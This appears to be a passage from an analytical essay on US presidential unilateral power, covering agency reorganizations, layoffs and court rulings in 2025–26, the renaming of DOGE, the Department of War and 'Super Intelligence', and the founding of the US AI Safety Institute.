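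Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found no political cycle in civil service departures. This conflicts only partly with the results of Bolton and colleagues, who also found a stable workforce overall, with clear effects only near the top. Neither study covers the dismissals and job reclassifications of Trump's second term.

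Mark Richardson surveyed federal executives and found that career officials who saw their agency as politicized were more likely to leave and less likely to do the things that build policy expertise, so even those who stay may learn less. Officials who disagreed with their agency's appointees were also more likely to see politicization, so disagreement may explain part of the pattern.

### Counting research and voluntary guidance

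All of these output studies count units that are roughly comparable. Lawsuits vary greatly in importance, but each has a defendant and a filing date, and a fall from 67 to 16 is clearly meaningful. Counts of research reports are much harder to interpret, because one report may take three years and another a week. The total, like a PART score, can also stay the same when an office changes what it studies.

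This kind of shift may not show up in totals, even in routine work. Lewis cites research by Sanford Gordon showing that Republican appointees steered government contracts toward Republican districts, which they could have done without changing the number of contracts.

Voluntary guidance adds another difficulty because nobody can violate it, so it produces no fines or court orders for the agency to report. Its effect depends on whether companies change their practices, but they may do so for other reasons or keep the details private.

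Wood also had four years of monthly figures from before Reagan took office. A new office has no such baseline, and much of what it publishes in the first year under new leaders will come from projects their predecessors approved. Both problems limit what anyone can infer from the AI center's publications.

Work that people decide not to do is the hardest to detect. Moynihan argues in *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity* that politicization discourages officials from passing on accurate but unwelcome information. An enforcement lawyer who drops a case lowers the yearly total, but no public record changes when a scientist decides not to run a test because the result might annoy an appointee. To find such gaps, a researcher would have to compare each project an office had planned with what it later released, and ask the people who left what they had been working on.

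## Reorganizing agencies and issuing directives without Congress

Anne Gorsuch reorganized the EPA's enforcement office three times in a year without a vote in Congress. Presidents and department heads make many such changes by order, and Congress rarely reverses them.

### The advantage of moving first

In a 1999 article on unilateral action, Terry Moe and William Howell proposed that the obstacles to passing a law help presidents who act by order instead. To get a new law, a president needs both houses of Congress to pass a bill, and opponents can stop it in a subcommittee or full committee, or with a Senate filibuster. An order changes policy at once. Opponents then have to pass a bill to undo it, and the president's allies can block that bill in the same ways.

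If the bill passes anyway, the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if everyone votes. The order therefore survives if at least 146 representatives or 34 senators side with the president. Moe and Howell cite a count in which Congress had overridden only about 7 percent of vetoes.

They illustrate the advantage of acting first with a model that places policies along a line. In an example with invented numbers, the line runs from 0 to 10, the median member of Congress wants 4, and the president wants 10. The member whose vote decides whether a veto survives wants 7. If the current policy is 2 and only Congress can change it, Congress passes a bill setting it at 4, and the president signs because 4 is closer to 10. A president who can act first sets it at 7 instead. Most members would like to move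 it back toward 4, but the deciding member already has the policy they want and will help sustain a veto. An order at 8 would not last, because the deciding member would prefer any policy between 6 and 8 and would vote to override a veto of a bill that set one.

The model also covers a policy that starts close to what the president wants, such as 9. Congress can bring it down to 5, which the deciding member likes as much as 9. Moe and Howell then let the president move it back up to 7 by order. This step is harder to believe, because the president would be contradicting a statute Congress had just passed, and a court would probably strike down the order. Moe and Howell acknowledge that the model omits the courts. They think it errs more in the other direction, by assuming Congress can act whenever enough members want to.

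Members of Congress care more about their own voters than about the powers of Congress. When a president issues a civil rights order, members support or oppose it depending on whether their districts like it, and few ask whether the president should have left the matter to Congress. Moe and Howell therefore expect presidents to be boldest where organized interests at home have little at stake, especially in foreign policy, and more cautious elsewhere. Presidents also have more freedom to act alone where Congress has written broad laws, as it often does when it depends on an agency's expertise or wants to avoid a divisive decision.

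Howell developed the theory in his book *Power without Persuasion* (2003) and tested it on the significant executive orders of presidents since the Second World War. Presidents issued more of these orders when the majority in Congress was small and divided, and fewer when the other party controlled Congress. The second result conflicts with the popular idea that presidents issue orders mainly because a hostile Congress blocks their bills. Howell's counts do not include the department orders and internal instructions that direct most small offices, so they are weaker evidence about those kinds of directives.

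Congress can most easily resist an order that costs money, because the president can block a bill that would overturn the order but needs Congress to pass one that funds it. Moe and Howell expect presidents to prefer orders that need no new money, or to start a program with existing funds and ask for more once it has supporters. John F. Kennedy did this with the Peace Corps, creating it by executive order in March 1961, before Congress established it in law that September.

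When Congress does nothing about an order, it is hard to tell whether it approves. Whittington and Carpenter, in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development*, criticize scholars who assume that Congress wanted whatever it left alone, and argue that it often acquiesces because it cannot mount a response. They also describe the US president's unilateral powers as "comparatively anemic" next to those of presidents in most other countries with a similar system. That is compatible with Moe and Howell's theory, which is about how far presidents can stretch the powers they have.

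### Agencies created by order

In "Agencies by Presidential Design" (2002), Howell and David Lewis examined 425 federal agencies established between 1946 and 1995. Presidents and their subordinates had used these powers to create more than half of them without a statute. As the theory predicts, presidents created more agencies this way when Congress found it harder to legislate.

Congress is more likely than a president to put a new agency outside the cabinet departments, place a board in charge, or give its leaders fixed terms, because members know that a president they dislike may one day run it. A president who creates an agency doesn't have this worry while in office, and Howell and Lewis found that agencies created by executive action were significantly less insulated from presidential control.

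Lewis's book *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) also found that insulated agencies tended to survive longer. In a related article, Lewis found that about 62 percent of the agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997, and that a change in political control was one of the main causes.

A count of agencies gives a small advisory office the same weight as a large regulator, so "more than half" does not mean more than half of the government's work or money. It still suggests that many offices depend on the goodwill of whoever holds power, since a new order can abolish an office that an earlier order created. A new president may instead prefer to keep such an office and use its staff, budget and contacts for something else.

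### What the law allows

Restructuring an agency that Congress established by statute is harder for a president. For about fifty years, presidents could ask Congress in advance for permission. Congress first gave Herbert Hoover general authority to reorganize agencies, and later gave similar authority to eight other presidents for limited periods. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson recounts this history in her dissent in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees* (2025).

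Under the Reorganization Act of 1939, Franklin Roosevelt could send Congress a plan that took effect unless both houses voted against it within 60 days. He used the act to set up the Executive Office of the President. Later versions let either house reject a plan alone. Richard Nixon created the EPA with a reorganization plan in 1970. By the time Congress last granted the authority, presidents had submitted 126 plans, of which 93 took effect and Congress rejected 33.

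These acts gave presidents part of the advantage of moving first, because a plan went ahead if Congress did nothing. But Congress kept a much stronger check on these plans than it has on an ordinary presidential order. The president could not veto a rejection, and under the later acts a simple majority in one house could stop a plan.

The Supreme Court ended that arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about deportation. It held that one house of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by itself, because a measure that changes anyone's legal rights or duties must pass both houses and be presented to the president. When Congress renewed the reorganization authority in 1984, it therefore required both houses to approve each plan by a joint resolution, which also needed the president's signature. A plan would now fail if Congress did nothing.

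The authority expired the same year, and Congress has not renewed it. George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump (in his first term) all asked for it unsuccessfully. Obama wanted to use it to consolidate several business and trade agencies. When Jackson wrote her dissent in July 2025, a bill to give Trump the authority was pending, and Congress had just left a similar proposal out of a large domestic policy law.

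A department secretary can rearrange offices whose structure is not set by statute, because a general law lets department heads make rules for how their departments distribute and perform their work. A 1950 reorganization plan also transferred to the secretary of commerce nearly all the functions that the department's bureaus and officers then had, and allowed the secretary to delegate them again. So if a statute requires NIST to do a kind of research without naming an office, the secretary can move the work from one office to another, merge the two offices, or rename them.

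Congress can limit this freedom in a spending law, for example by forbidding a department to use its funds to close or relocate offices. It often allows these changes if the appropriations committees agree. Such clauses are legally doubtful after *Chadha*, because they give two committees a power that even a full house of Congress cannot exercise alone. Departments have usually complied anyway, since the same committees write their next budget.

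### Layoffs and closures in 2025 and 2026

Lawsuits during Trump's second term have tested these limits, but most of the rulings so far are interim. A trial judge can issue a preliminary injunction, which forbids an action while a lawsuit goes on. A higher court can stay (suspend) the injunction. Judges base both decisions partly on who they think will win, and they can change their minds after hearing the whole case.

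On 11 February 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14210, which directed nearly all agencies to prepare for large-scale layoffs. Two weeks later, OMB and OPM told them to submit plans that would achieve the "maximum elimination of functions that are not statutorily mandated". Offices created by order rather than by statute were therefore the most exposed. Unions, nonprofits and local governments sued, and in May Judge Susan Illston in California blocked the order at 19 agencies, including 11 cabinet departments. An appeals court voted two to one against lifting her injunction, writing that the order "far exceeds the President's supervisory powers under the Constitution", as quoted by Truthout.

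The Solicitor General (2025), who represents the government before the Supreme Court, replied that a president does not need explicit permission from Congress to order agencies to plan lawful layoffs. On 8 July 2025, the Court stayed the injunction. It thought the government would probably succeed in showing that the order and the instructions from OMB and OPM were lawful, but expressed no view on any agency's plan. Justice Sonia Sotomayor said that presidents may not restructure agencies in ways that conflict with what Congress has required, but she agreed to the stay because the order told agencies to follow the law and the plans were not yet before the Court.

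Jackson thought the Court had ignored the facts. She pointed out that nobody in the case claimed that a president may restructure the government alone. The administration said it was making ordinary staffing decisions. The plaintiffs said it was dismantling agencies, and they submitted 68 sworn declarations to the government's one. By mid-May, about 40 rounds of layoffs were under way at 17 agencies. The proposals included cutting about 93 percent of the staff of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health and more than half of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department. Cuts that large could end an agency's work even if its statute stayed the same.

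Six days later, the Court issued another stay, in *McMahon v. New York*, this time without giving reasons. A judge in Massachusetts had ordered the Department of Education to take back nearly 1,400 employees it had laid off as part of Trump's effort to close the department. The stay let the layoffs go ahead while the case continued. It did not establish that a president can close a department that Congress created, and the administration said it was not claiming that power.

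These stays may still have lasting effects, because employees who have spent a year in other jobs may not return even if they win. Moe and Howell argued that a president who acts first can get much of what he wants even when the other branches eventually respond, because their response may take years. They also expected the Supreme Court to side with presidents more often than not, partly because presidents choose the justices and partly because the Court relies on the executive branch to enforce its decisions. The two stays fit this prediction, but they would also fit if the justices simply agreed with the administration's reading of the law.

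The Court had left the agencies' plans open to challenge, and in September 2025 a divided appeals court let the trial judge examine them privately (Farah, 2025, *Appeals court orders government to reveal reorganization plans*). A year later, in a separate lawsuit, another judge in California ruled on one of the most ambitious plans.

The Department of Agriculture announced in July 2025 that it would move thousands of employees out of Washington. In March 2026 it said it would also move the Forest Service's headquarters to Salt Lake City and close all nine of the service's regional offices and 23 research facilities, according to Gardner (2026), in *Judge Stops USDA's Radical Restructuring, For Now*. The secretary said publicly that the plan involved no layoffs, but the department acknowledged in its planning document that the approach would reduce the workforce by 23 percent because many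 employees would leave rather than move.

In its fiscal year 2026 spending law, Congress barred the Department of Agriculture from reorganizing without the approval of the House and Senate appropriations committees. Judge Vince Chhabria called this provision "significant" at an earlier stage of the case, according to *Judge extends temporary pause in USDA relocations as he considers indefinite freeze* (Heckman, 2026). Both sides agreed that the committee-approval clause was unconstitutional, and the administration argued that without it, the department could reorganize as it liked. On 13 October 2026, Chhabria rejected this argument and halted the reorganization. He thought it "highly unlikely" that Congress would have wanted the law to work that way, as Raw Story's *Judge slams brakes on Trump’s ‘unlawful’ plan to uproot thousands* (2026) recounts. On his reading, removing the committee-approval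 clause leaves the ban on reorganizing in place, so a department that challenges the committees' role could end up with less freedom than before.

Chhabria's order is also interim. Law360's *Unions, Nonprofits Get USDA Reorganization Plan Blocked* reports that he based it on a finding that the plan probably amounted to "reprogramming", which the spending restrictions prohibited. Reprogramming means moving money from the purposes Congress approved to others. A department whose spending law had no such restriction might have won.

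Congress used the same method against layoffs. The law that ended the government shutdown on 12 November 2025 barred agencies from starting or carrying out layoffs through 30 January 2026. In December, Illston ordered several agencies to withdraw layoff notices, according to AFGE, one of the unions that sued. In January she let the State Department's notices stand because they predated both her injunction and the spending deal, though she called it "a very close call", as Bloomberg Government reported in *State Department Layoff Notices Can Remain in Effect, Judge Says* (2026). The unions and the administration later reached a settlement in principle over the shutdown layoffs, according to Law360's *Unions, Feds Reach Deal In Gov't Shutdown Layoffs Suit*.

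A judge in Rhode Island temporarily stopped the administration from eliminating the main programs of the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, which helps settle labor disputes. The judge found that the attempt was probably unlawful because Congress had neither repealed the relevant law nor changed the agency's funding, according to Just Security.

In these cases, the challengers could point to something specific that Congress had required or forbidden. They had more trouble when they attacked a general order to plan layoffs "consistent with applicable law". A handful of interim rulings cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that an office is safer if Congress has named it, given it duties, or set money aside for it.

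In another case, a trial judge found that OPM had wrongfully fired about 25,000 probationary workers, most of them recent hires, soon after Trump took office. The government has appealed, arguing that OPM acted within its authority and that the workers are "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*. The dispute is partly over who has the power to dismiss the workers, so the government could lose even if the agencies that employed them could lawfully have fired them.

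### Removing commissioners

The Supreme Court issued a final decision on one of these powers on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, six justices held that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from removal by the president. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition laws, and its statute allowed the president to remove any of its five commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

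In March 2025, Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He didn't accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the grounds for removal listed in the FTC's statute, but told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that upheld the statute's limits on removing FTC commissioners. On 22 September 2025, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court suspended the order reinstating her, and she stayed out of office while the justices considered the case.

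Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so officials who use part of it must answer to the president. They can do so only if the president can remove them. *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision, had treated the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts found that the work is plainly executive today, since the commission issues binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues in federal court. The Court overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

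Sotomayor, joined by Jackson and Elena Kagan, answered that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and that early officials and judges disagreed about removal much more than the majority acknowledged. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be an exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protections for the Reserve's governors because of the Reserve's distinct historical tradition.

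Dozens of other agencies have commissioners with similar protections, and those protections now look unlikely to survive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The decision removes one of the main differences between agencies created by Congress and those created by presidents. Lewis's finding that insulated agencies last longer may therefore not hold in the future.

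Congress could respond by taking powers away from the commissions. But Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in a concurring opinion that a president would probably veto such a bill, so Congress might need two thirds of both chambers. Moe and Howell describe the same obstacle, except that here the Court changed the status quo. The Congressional Research Service lists other options, such as requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present or a larger majority for important votes. These rules would slow a commission down whichever party controlled it.

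The Court did not decide whether a president can directly fire lower officials whom a department head appoints, or what the ruling means for civil servants. Four months later, Judge Furman ruled against the firings of career officials under Article II. He wrote that accepting the administration's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system, Wagner reported. His ruling binds far fewer people than a Supreme Court decision. *Slaughter* makes little difference at NIST, whose director never had a commissioner's protection from removal.

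### Changing instructions

In most unilateral action, a president or a secretary tells officials to start, stop or change some kind of work without reorganizing the agency. The instruction may be an executive order, a proclamation, a national security directive or a memo from OMB. Moe and Howell point out that presidents make much of their policy by telling agencies how to interpret and carry out existing programs, which often requires no new money and so avoids Congress's strongest check.

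The simplest directive revokes an earlier one. In 1984, Ronald Reagan's administration stopped giving family planning aid to foreign organizations that performed or promoted abortion. Bill Clinton dropped this condition, George W. Bush restored it, Obama dropped it, Trump restored it, Joe Biden dropped it, and Trump restored it again in 2025. Congress funded foreign aid throughout, and the law authorizing the aid did not change. But each time a president restored the condition, the organizations had to change their work or lose the money.

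When a president revokes an order, officials can no longer rely on it, but the regulations, published guides and signed agreements they have already finished remain until someone cancels them. Presidents therefore often tell agencies to review work done under the previous administration. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI and called for such a review.

The effect of an order to review an agency's work depends on the kind of work. In March 2017, Trump told the EPA to review the Clean Power Plan, Obama's regulation of carbon emissions from power plants. The repeal took more than two years because the agency had to propose it, take public comments and justify its decision well enough to stand up in court. Officials can usually withdraw voluntary guidance much faster, since nobody has a legal duty to follow it. The effect also depends on who carries out the order. When told to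 find anything "inconsistent" with the new president's policy, one manager may cancel a whole project while another changes a few words in its description.

Directives can also change an agency's dealings with outsiders. An agency can add new conditions to its next round of grants if the law funding them allows it. Changing existing grants and contracts is riskier because the other party may have a legal right to the original terms. Trump took that risk with federal unions in Executive Order 14251, which ended collective bargaining at certain agencies on national security grounds. A trial judge ordered the government to recognize the unions' rights while their lawsuit continued, but an appeals court threw out that order in February 2026. The judges found that the unions had not shown they were likely to prove retaliation by Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Voids Order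 Restoring Federal Union Contracts* (2026). The interim ruling leaves thousands of employees without collective bargaining rights for now.

Research agreements between an agency and a company are easier to change, because both sides usually enter them voluntarily and want to keep working together. If officials ask for different tests, the company can agree, negotiate or withdraw. No one is likely to sue in any of these cases, so the change may not appear in court records or the agency's published rules.

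## Renaming agencies by presidential order

Outsiders notice a new name much sooner than a renegotiated research agreement, but the name may be all that has changed. Since January 2025, Trump has ordered three prominent name changes. He renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, gave the Defense Department a second title, and told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

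### What a name does in law

Congress gives powers, duties and money to particular agencies, and an agency keeps all of these even if the president uses a new name for it. A contract signed under the new name still binds the agency, as long as it is clear which agency signed.

When Congress changes a name or moves a job to a new office, it can also specify how to read older documents. In 2004 it created a director of national intelligence to take over leadership of the intelligence agencies from the head of the CIA. Under a clause reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, any mention of the CIA's head in that role, in any law, regulation or other federal record, counts as a mention of the new director. This moved duties scattered through decades of statutes to the new office at once. A president cannot impose such a clause by order, because it would amend the statutes.

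Many agency names do not come from Congress, including the one AISI had until 2025. Congress can also ban a name, though such bans are easy to get around. A defense law enacted over Trump's veto in January 2021 required the military to remove names honoring the Confederacy from its bases. Fort Bragg, named for a Confederate general, became Fort Liberty. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth restored the name Fort Bragg, this time in honor of Roland Bragg, a private who fought in the Second World War.

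### The US DOGE Service

Barack Obama's administration set up the US Digital Service (USDS) in 2014, after the failed launch of its health insurance website. The service was part of the Office of Management and Budget, and its job was to help agencies build better software. On 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14158, which "publicly renamed" it the US DOGE Service, keeping the initials USDS. DOGE stands for his planned "Department of Government Efficiency".

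Most of the order concerned changes other than the name. Trump took the office out of OMB and had its administrator report to the White House chief of staff. He created a temporary organization within the office, due to end on 4 July 2026, to carry out his efficiency program. He told every agency head to set up a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a personnel specialist and a lawyer. Agencies also had to give the office access to their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. Three weeks later, in his order on layoffs, he gave the team leaders a say in which vacancies their agencies could fill.

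Taking over an existing office had practical advantages. Trump had first described DOGE as a group that would advise from outside the government, but a 1972 law requires many outside advisory committees to hold open meetings and have a balanced membership. The Digital Service was already inside the government, had funding, and could hire technical specialists for limited terms without the usual competition. The temporary organization could also borrow employees from other agencies and use volunteers.

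The administration dismissed about 40 of the old staff in mid-February 2025. On 25 February another 21 resigned together, writing that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems or dismantle public services. Within five weeks, the office had lost many of the people who had helped agencies run their programs.

DOGE's legal status remained unsettled after the renaming. The administration wanted it to count as an agency under the law that lets agencies lend each other staff, but not under the laws on public records and privacy. In February 2025, Judge John Bates called DOGE a "Goldilocks entity," meaning one that was an agency only when that was convenient. Official titles also did not reliably show who was in charge, since Trump had picked Elon Musk to lead the effort but Musk was never the service's administrator.

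Trump could have given the Digital Service the same reporting line, teams and access to data under its old name. The name probably helped with recruitment and publicity, since people who wanted to cut the government knew where to apply. But the rest of the order gave DOGE its reach, and much of it was centralization. (The name has lasted well. In autumn 2026 the White House website still listed "Reform Government (DOGE)" among its top priorities.)

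### The Department of War

Trump's Executive Order 14347, signed on 5 September 2025, had limited legal effect. It let the Defense Department use "Department of War" as a secondary title in correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and other non-statutory documents, and let its secretary, Pete Hegseth, use "Secretary of War". The names in statutes remained controlling until Congress changed them. Other agencies had to accept the secondary titles unless they would cause confusion about legal or international obligations. Trump gave Hegseth 60 days to recommend how to make the change permanent.

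The order therefore did not change the department's legal name. Congress had created a Department of War in 1789. In 1947 it reorganized the armed services under a single secretary, and in 1949 it named the combined organization the Department of Defense. The old War Department had mainly run the Army, and Trump applied its name to a much larger institution.

The department quickly moved its website to war.gov and began changing signs. In January 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress, estimated that a modest renaming would cost about $10 million and a broad, rapid one up to $125 million. It said that changing the name in statute could cost hundreds of millions. The department spends around a trillion dollars a year, so even $125 million is about 0.01 percent of its annual spending. Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on whether the new name changes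 how the military thinks.

Republican members of Congress introduced bills to make the new name official, but the annual defense law that Trump signed in December 2025 still used the old one. Courts can handle lawsuits that use either name. When the AI company Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026, it named the "U.S. Department of War" as a defendant, although statutes call the same body the Department of Defense.

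Trump argued in the order that the new title would sharpen the department's focus and show adversaries that the country was willing to fight. Later that month, Hegseth announced stricter fitness and grooming standards to an audience of generals and admirals. Those standards don't show that the new name changed the military's work, because Hegseth had been promising a "warrior ethos" since he took office and had the authority to set them under either title.

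### The Super Intelligence order

Trump's third renaming applied to a technology, AI, and so to the wording used by every agency that works with it. He announced it in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, according to *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026). He then ran a poll on Truth Social, where 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc found no other consultation cited in the order. Trump signed it on 29 September after a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

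Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" "to the maximum extent permitted by law" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order applies only going forward. Statutes keep the old term, and so do existing regulations, contracts, grants and other documents unless someone changes them separately.

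Dickey's *AI by any other name* explains that, for now, the order defines Super Intelligence using the legal definition of AI in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to propose legislation containing a federal definition of Super Intelligence, along with possible changes to existing laws that mention AI. The 60 days ran out on 28 November 2026, but a White House proposal changes no statute until Congress passes it.

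The borrowed definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so it includes spam filters. AI companies use "superintelligence", usually as one word, for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. An agency could therefore truthfully report that it has used Super Intelligence for twenty years and mislead readers who know only the industry's meaning. The abbreviation is also ambiguous at NIST, where "SI" has long meant the International System of Units, the modern metric system.

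A new statutory definition would matter much more than the new term. The current definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to a note on the government site GovInfo, the same act also added a section to NIST's statute, which gives NIST its duties on AI standards. If Congress replaced the definition with one that covered only the most advanced systems, NIST might lose its clearest authority to work on ordinary ones. Wiley's lawyers expect any proposal to affect the laws behind AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy as well.

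### Who uses the new term

On 8 October, nine days after signing the order, Trump declared that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the White House was still using the old term. The White House page announcing the change, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), appeared under a site menu with the entries "Lead the World in AI" and "AI.Gov".

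Two months later, officials were mostly complying, but several departments used both terms (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a program to secure the AI supply chain, introduced it as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down, apparently because someone had updated only the top of the page.

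The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. This is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because these are the titles of particular projects, such as "AI-extended Interfacial Separations" (AXIS), and changing them in the announcement would make the projects harder to find.

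NIST posted a notice that it was working to update its communications, and its AI center was renamed for the second time in 16 months. Renaming the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is harder because Congress has written that title into defense laws, and the order does not apply to statutes. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts think the new term is more aspirational than accurate. New bodies can adopt the term more easily, and the administration has set up a Super Intelligence Task Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

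Trump's order does not apply to states or to Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". The two orders do not conflict in law, because each man was instructing his own officials, although Giella describes Newsom's as a direct contradiction of Trump's. Newsom's agencies would have kept using the old term anyway, so his order was at least as symbolic as Trump's. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for frontier language models at or near superintelligence. If he is right, Congress and federal agencies will use "SI" to mean different things.

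Companies that deal with the government will have to keep track of both terms. Dickey expects them to find "SI" in agency materials while "AI" remains in state laws, contracts and the questionnaires they send to suppliers. A firm that searches new federal guidance only for "artificial intelligence" could miss a document that applies to it.

### Signal or show

The best argument for renaming is that a president needs to tell two million employees what matters, and most of them will never read a policy memo. They will see a new name in their email signatures and on the front door. Renaming also costs little and needs no vote, so Moe's theory predicts that presidents will use it. It may also influence people outside the government. Researchers who want federal grants will probably describe their projects in the new terms, and some may change the projects to fit.

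A name can also serve as a loyalty test. Once Trump had called users of the old term the enemy, officials who kept using it took a small risk, and those who switched showed they were willing to follow instructions. But the test is easy to pass, because an official who thinks the new term is absurd can type it as quickly as an enthusiast can. Widespread use is therefore weak evidence of what the staff believe or how they will respond to an instruction that requires some sacrifice.

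The argument that renaming is mostly show also rests on how easy renaming is. A president who plans to redirect an agency and one who only wants a headline can both rename it, so a new name is weak evidence of a plan to redirect it. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations often adopt the formal features outsiders expect while keeping their daily work separate. An agency can likewise adopt a president's vocabulary without changing its work, which may help it avoid interference.

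Outsiders' reactions cannot show whether a renamed agency has changed, because people can respond to a new name even when nothing else is different. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that changed to internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares gained about 74 percent more than expected in the ten days around the announcement, regardless of how much of their business involved the internet.

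Better evidence would come from inside the agencies. If a new name works as a signal, managers should change their hiring, spending and choice of projects after they hear it but before anyone gives them specific instructions. If the name is only for show, agencies will change their websites but not their internal plans. The DOGE order cannot test this because the new name arrived on the same day as new reporting lines and powers. The Department of War renaming is a slightly better test, but Hegseth was issuing other instructions throughout.

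The Super Intelligence order comes closest to a change of name alone, but it reached every agency at once, leaving no federal agency under the old rule for comparison. Researchers could compare agencies that switched quickly with those that switched slowly, but the quick ones were probably already keener on the president's program. A later president may provide a cleaner test by restoring "artificial intelligence" and changing nothing else. Until then, the most useful records are the lists of projects that agencies approved before September 2026, which anyone with access could compare with the projects the same offices start in 2027.

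## The 2025 conversion of the US AI Safety Institute

Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's secretary of commerce, renamed AISI in June 2025, when it was nineteen months old. He could change the institute without an act of Congress because no law had established it.

### How the institute began

Gina Raimondo, Joe Biden's secretary of commerce, announced the institute in early November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit in Britain. Biden had signed an executive order on AI a few days earlier. The Department of Commerce (2023) placed the institute inside NIST and asked it to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. The institute would also help develop standards for testing AI and authenticating AI-generated content, and would give outside researchers places to study AI's risks.

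Biden's order gave responsibilities to the Commerce Department, which set up the institute to help carry them out. Some accounts, including one from MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, credit the order itself with creating the institute. In *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy calls the institute's creation an agency-level administrative change and warns that the department could just as easily narrow the institute's work or end it.

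The institute was also small. NIST received $10 million to establish it in fiscal year 2024, while the agency's overall budget fell by more than 10 percent, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). The Center for AI Policy found that the United States had announced less funding for its institute than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore had for theirs.

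Support for the institute was broad. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, urged Congress to keep it, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. Industry, academic and policy groups also asked Congress for the $48 million that NIST wanted for work that included the institute's, as the Federation of American Scientists reported. But Congress did not write the institute into law. (A later House bill, reproduced by Bill Sponsor, would require NIST to establish the center under its 2025 name, with "safety" among its concerns.)

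Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024. She came from Biden's White House, where she had been a key contributor to the design of the AI order, according to a colleague quoted by the Department of Commerce. Her post does not match any of those the *Plum Book* listed as political at NIST that year, so a count of appointees would have missed her connection to the White House. The choice is consistent with Terry Moe's account, since Biden's administration picked someone who had helped write the new program to carry it out.

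### What AISI was doing by the end of 2024

In May 2024 Raimondo published a strategic vision for the institute and announced a network of similar institutes in other countries, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The vision rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. It identified several practical problems, including a lack of standard measurements for the most advanced models, poorly developed testing methods, and too little coordination at home and abroad. By the autumn the department had also assembled a consortium of about 280 members to work on AI safety, according to the Department of Commerce.

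The institute could not require companies to submit models for testing, so it relied on agreements. On 29 August 2024 it announced memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would study how to measure the models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

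Elon Musk's company xAI signed a similar agreement under Biden, but neither side announced it. The agreement became public in March 2025, when a former Biden adviser mentioned it on a podcast (Axios, 2025). By then, Musk's DOGE effort had put the institute's future in doubt.

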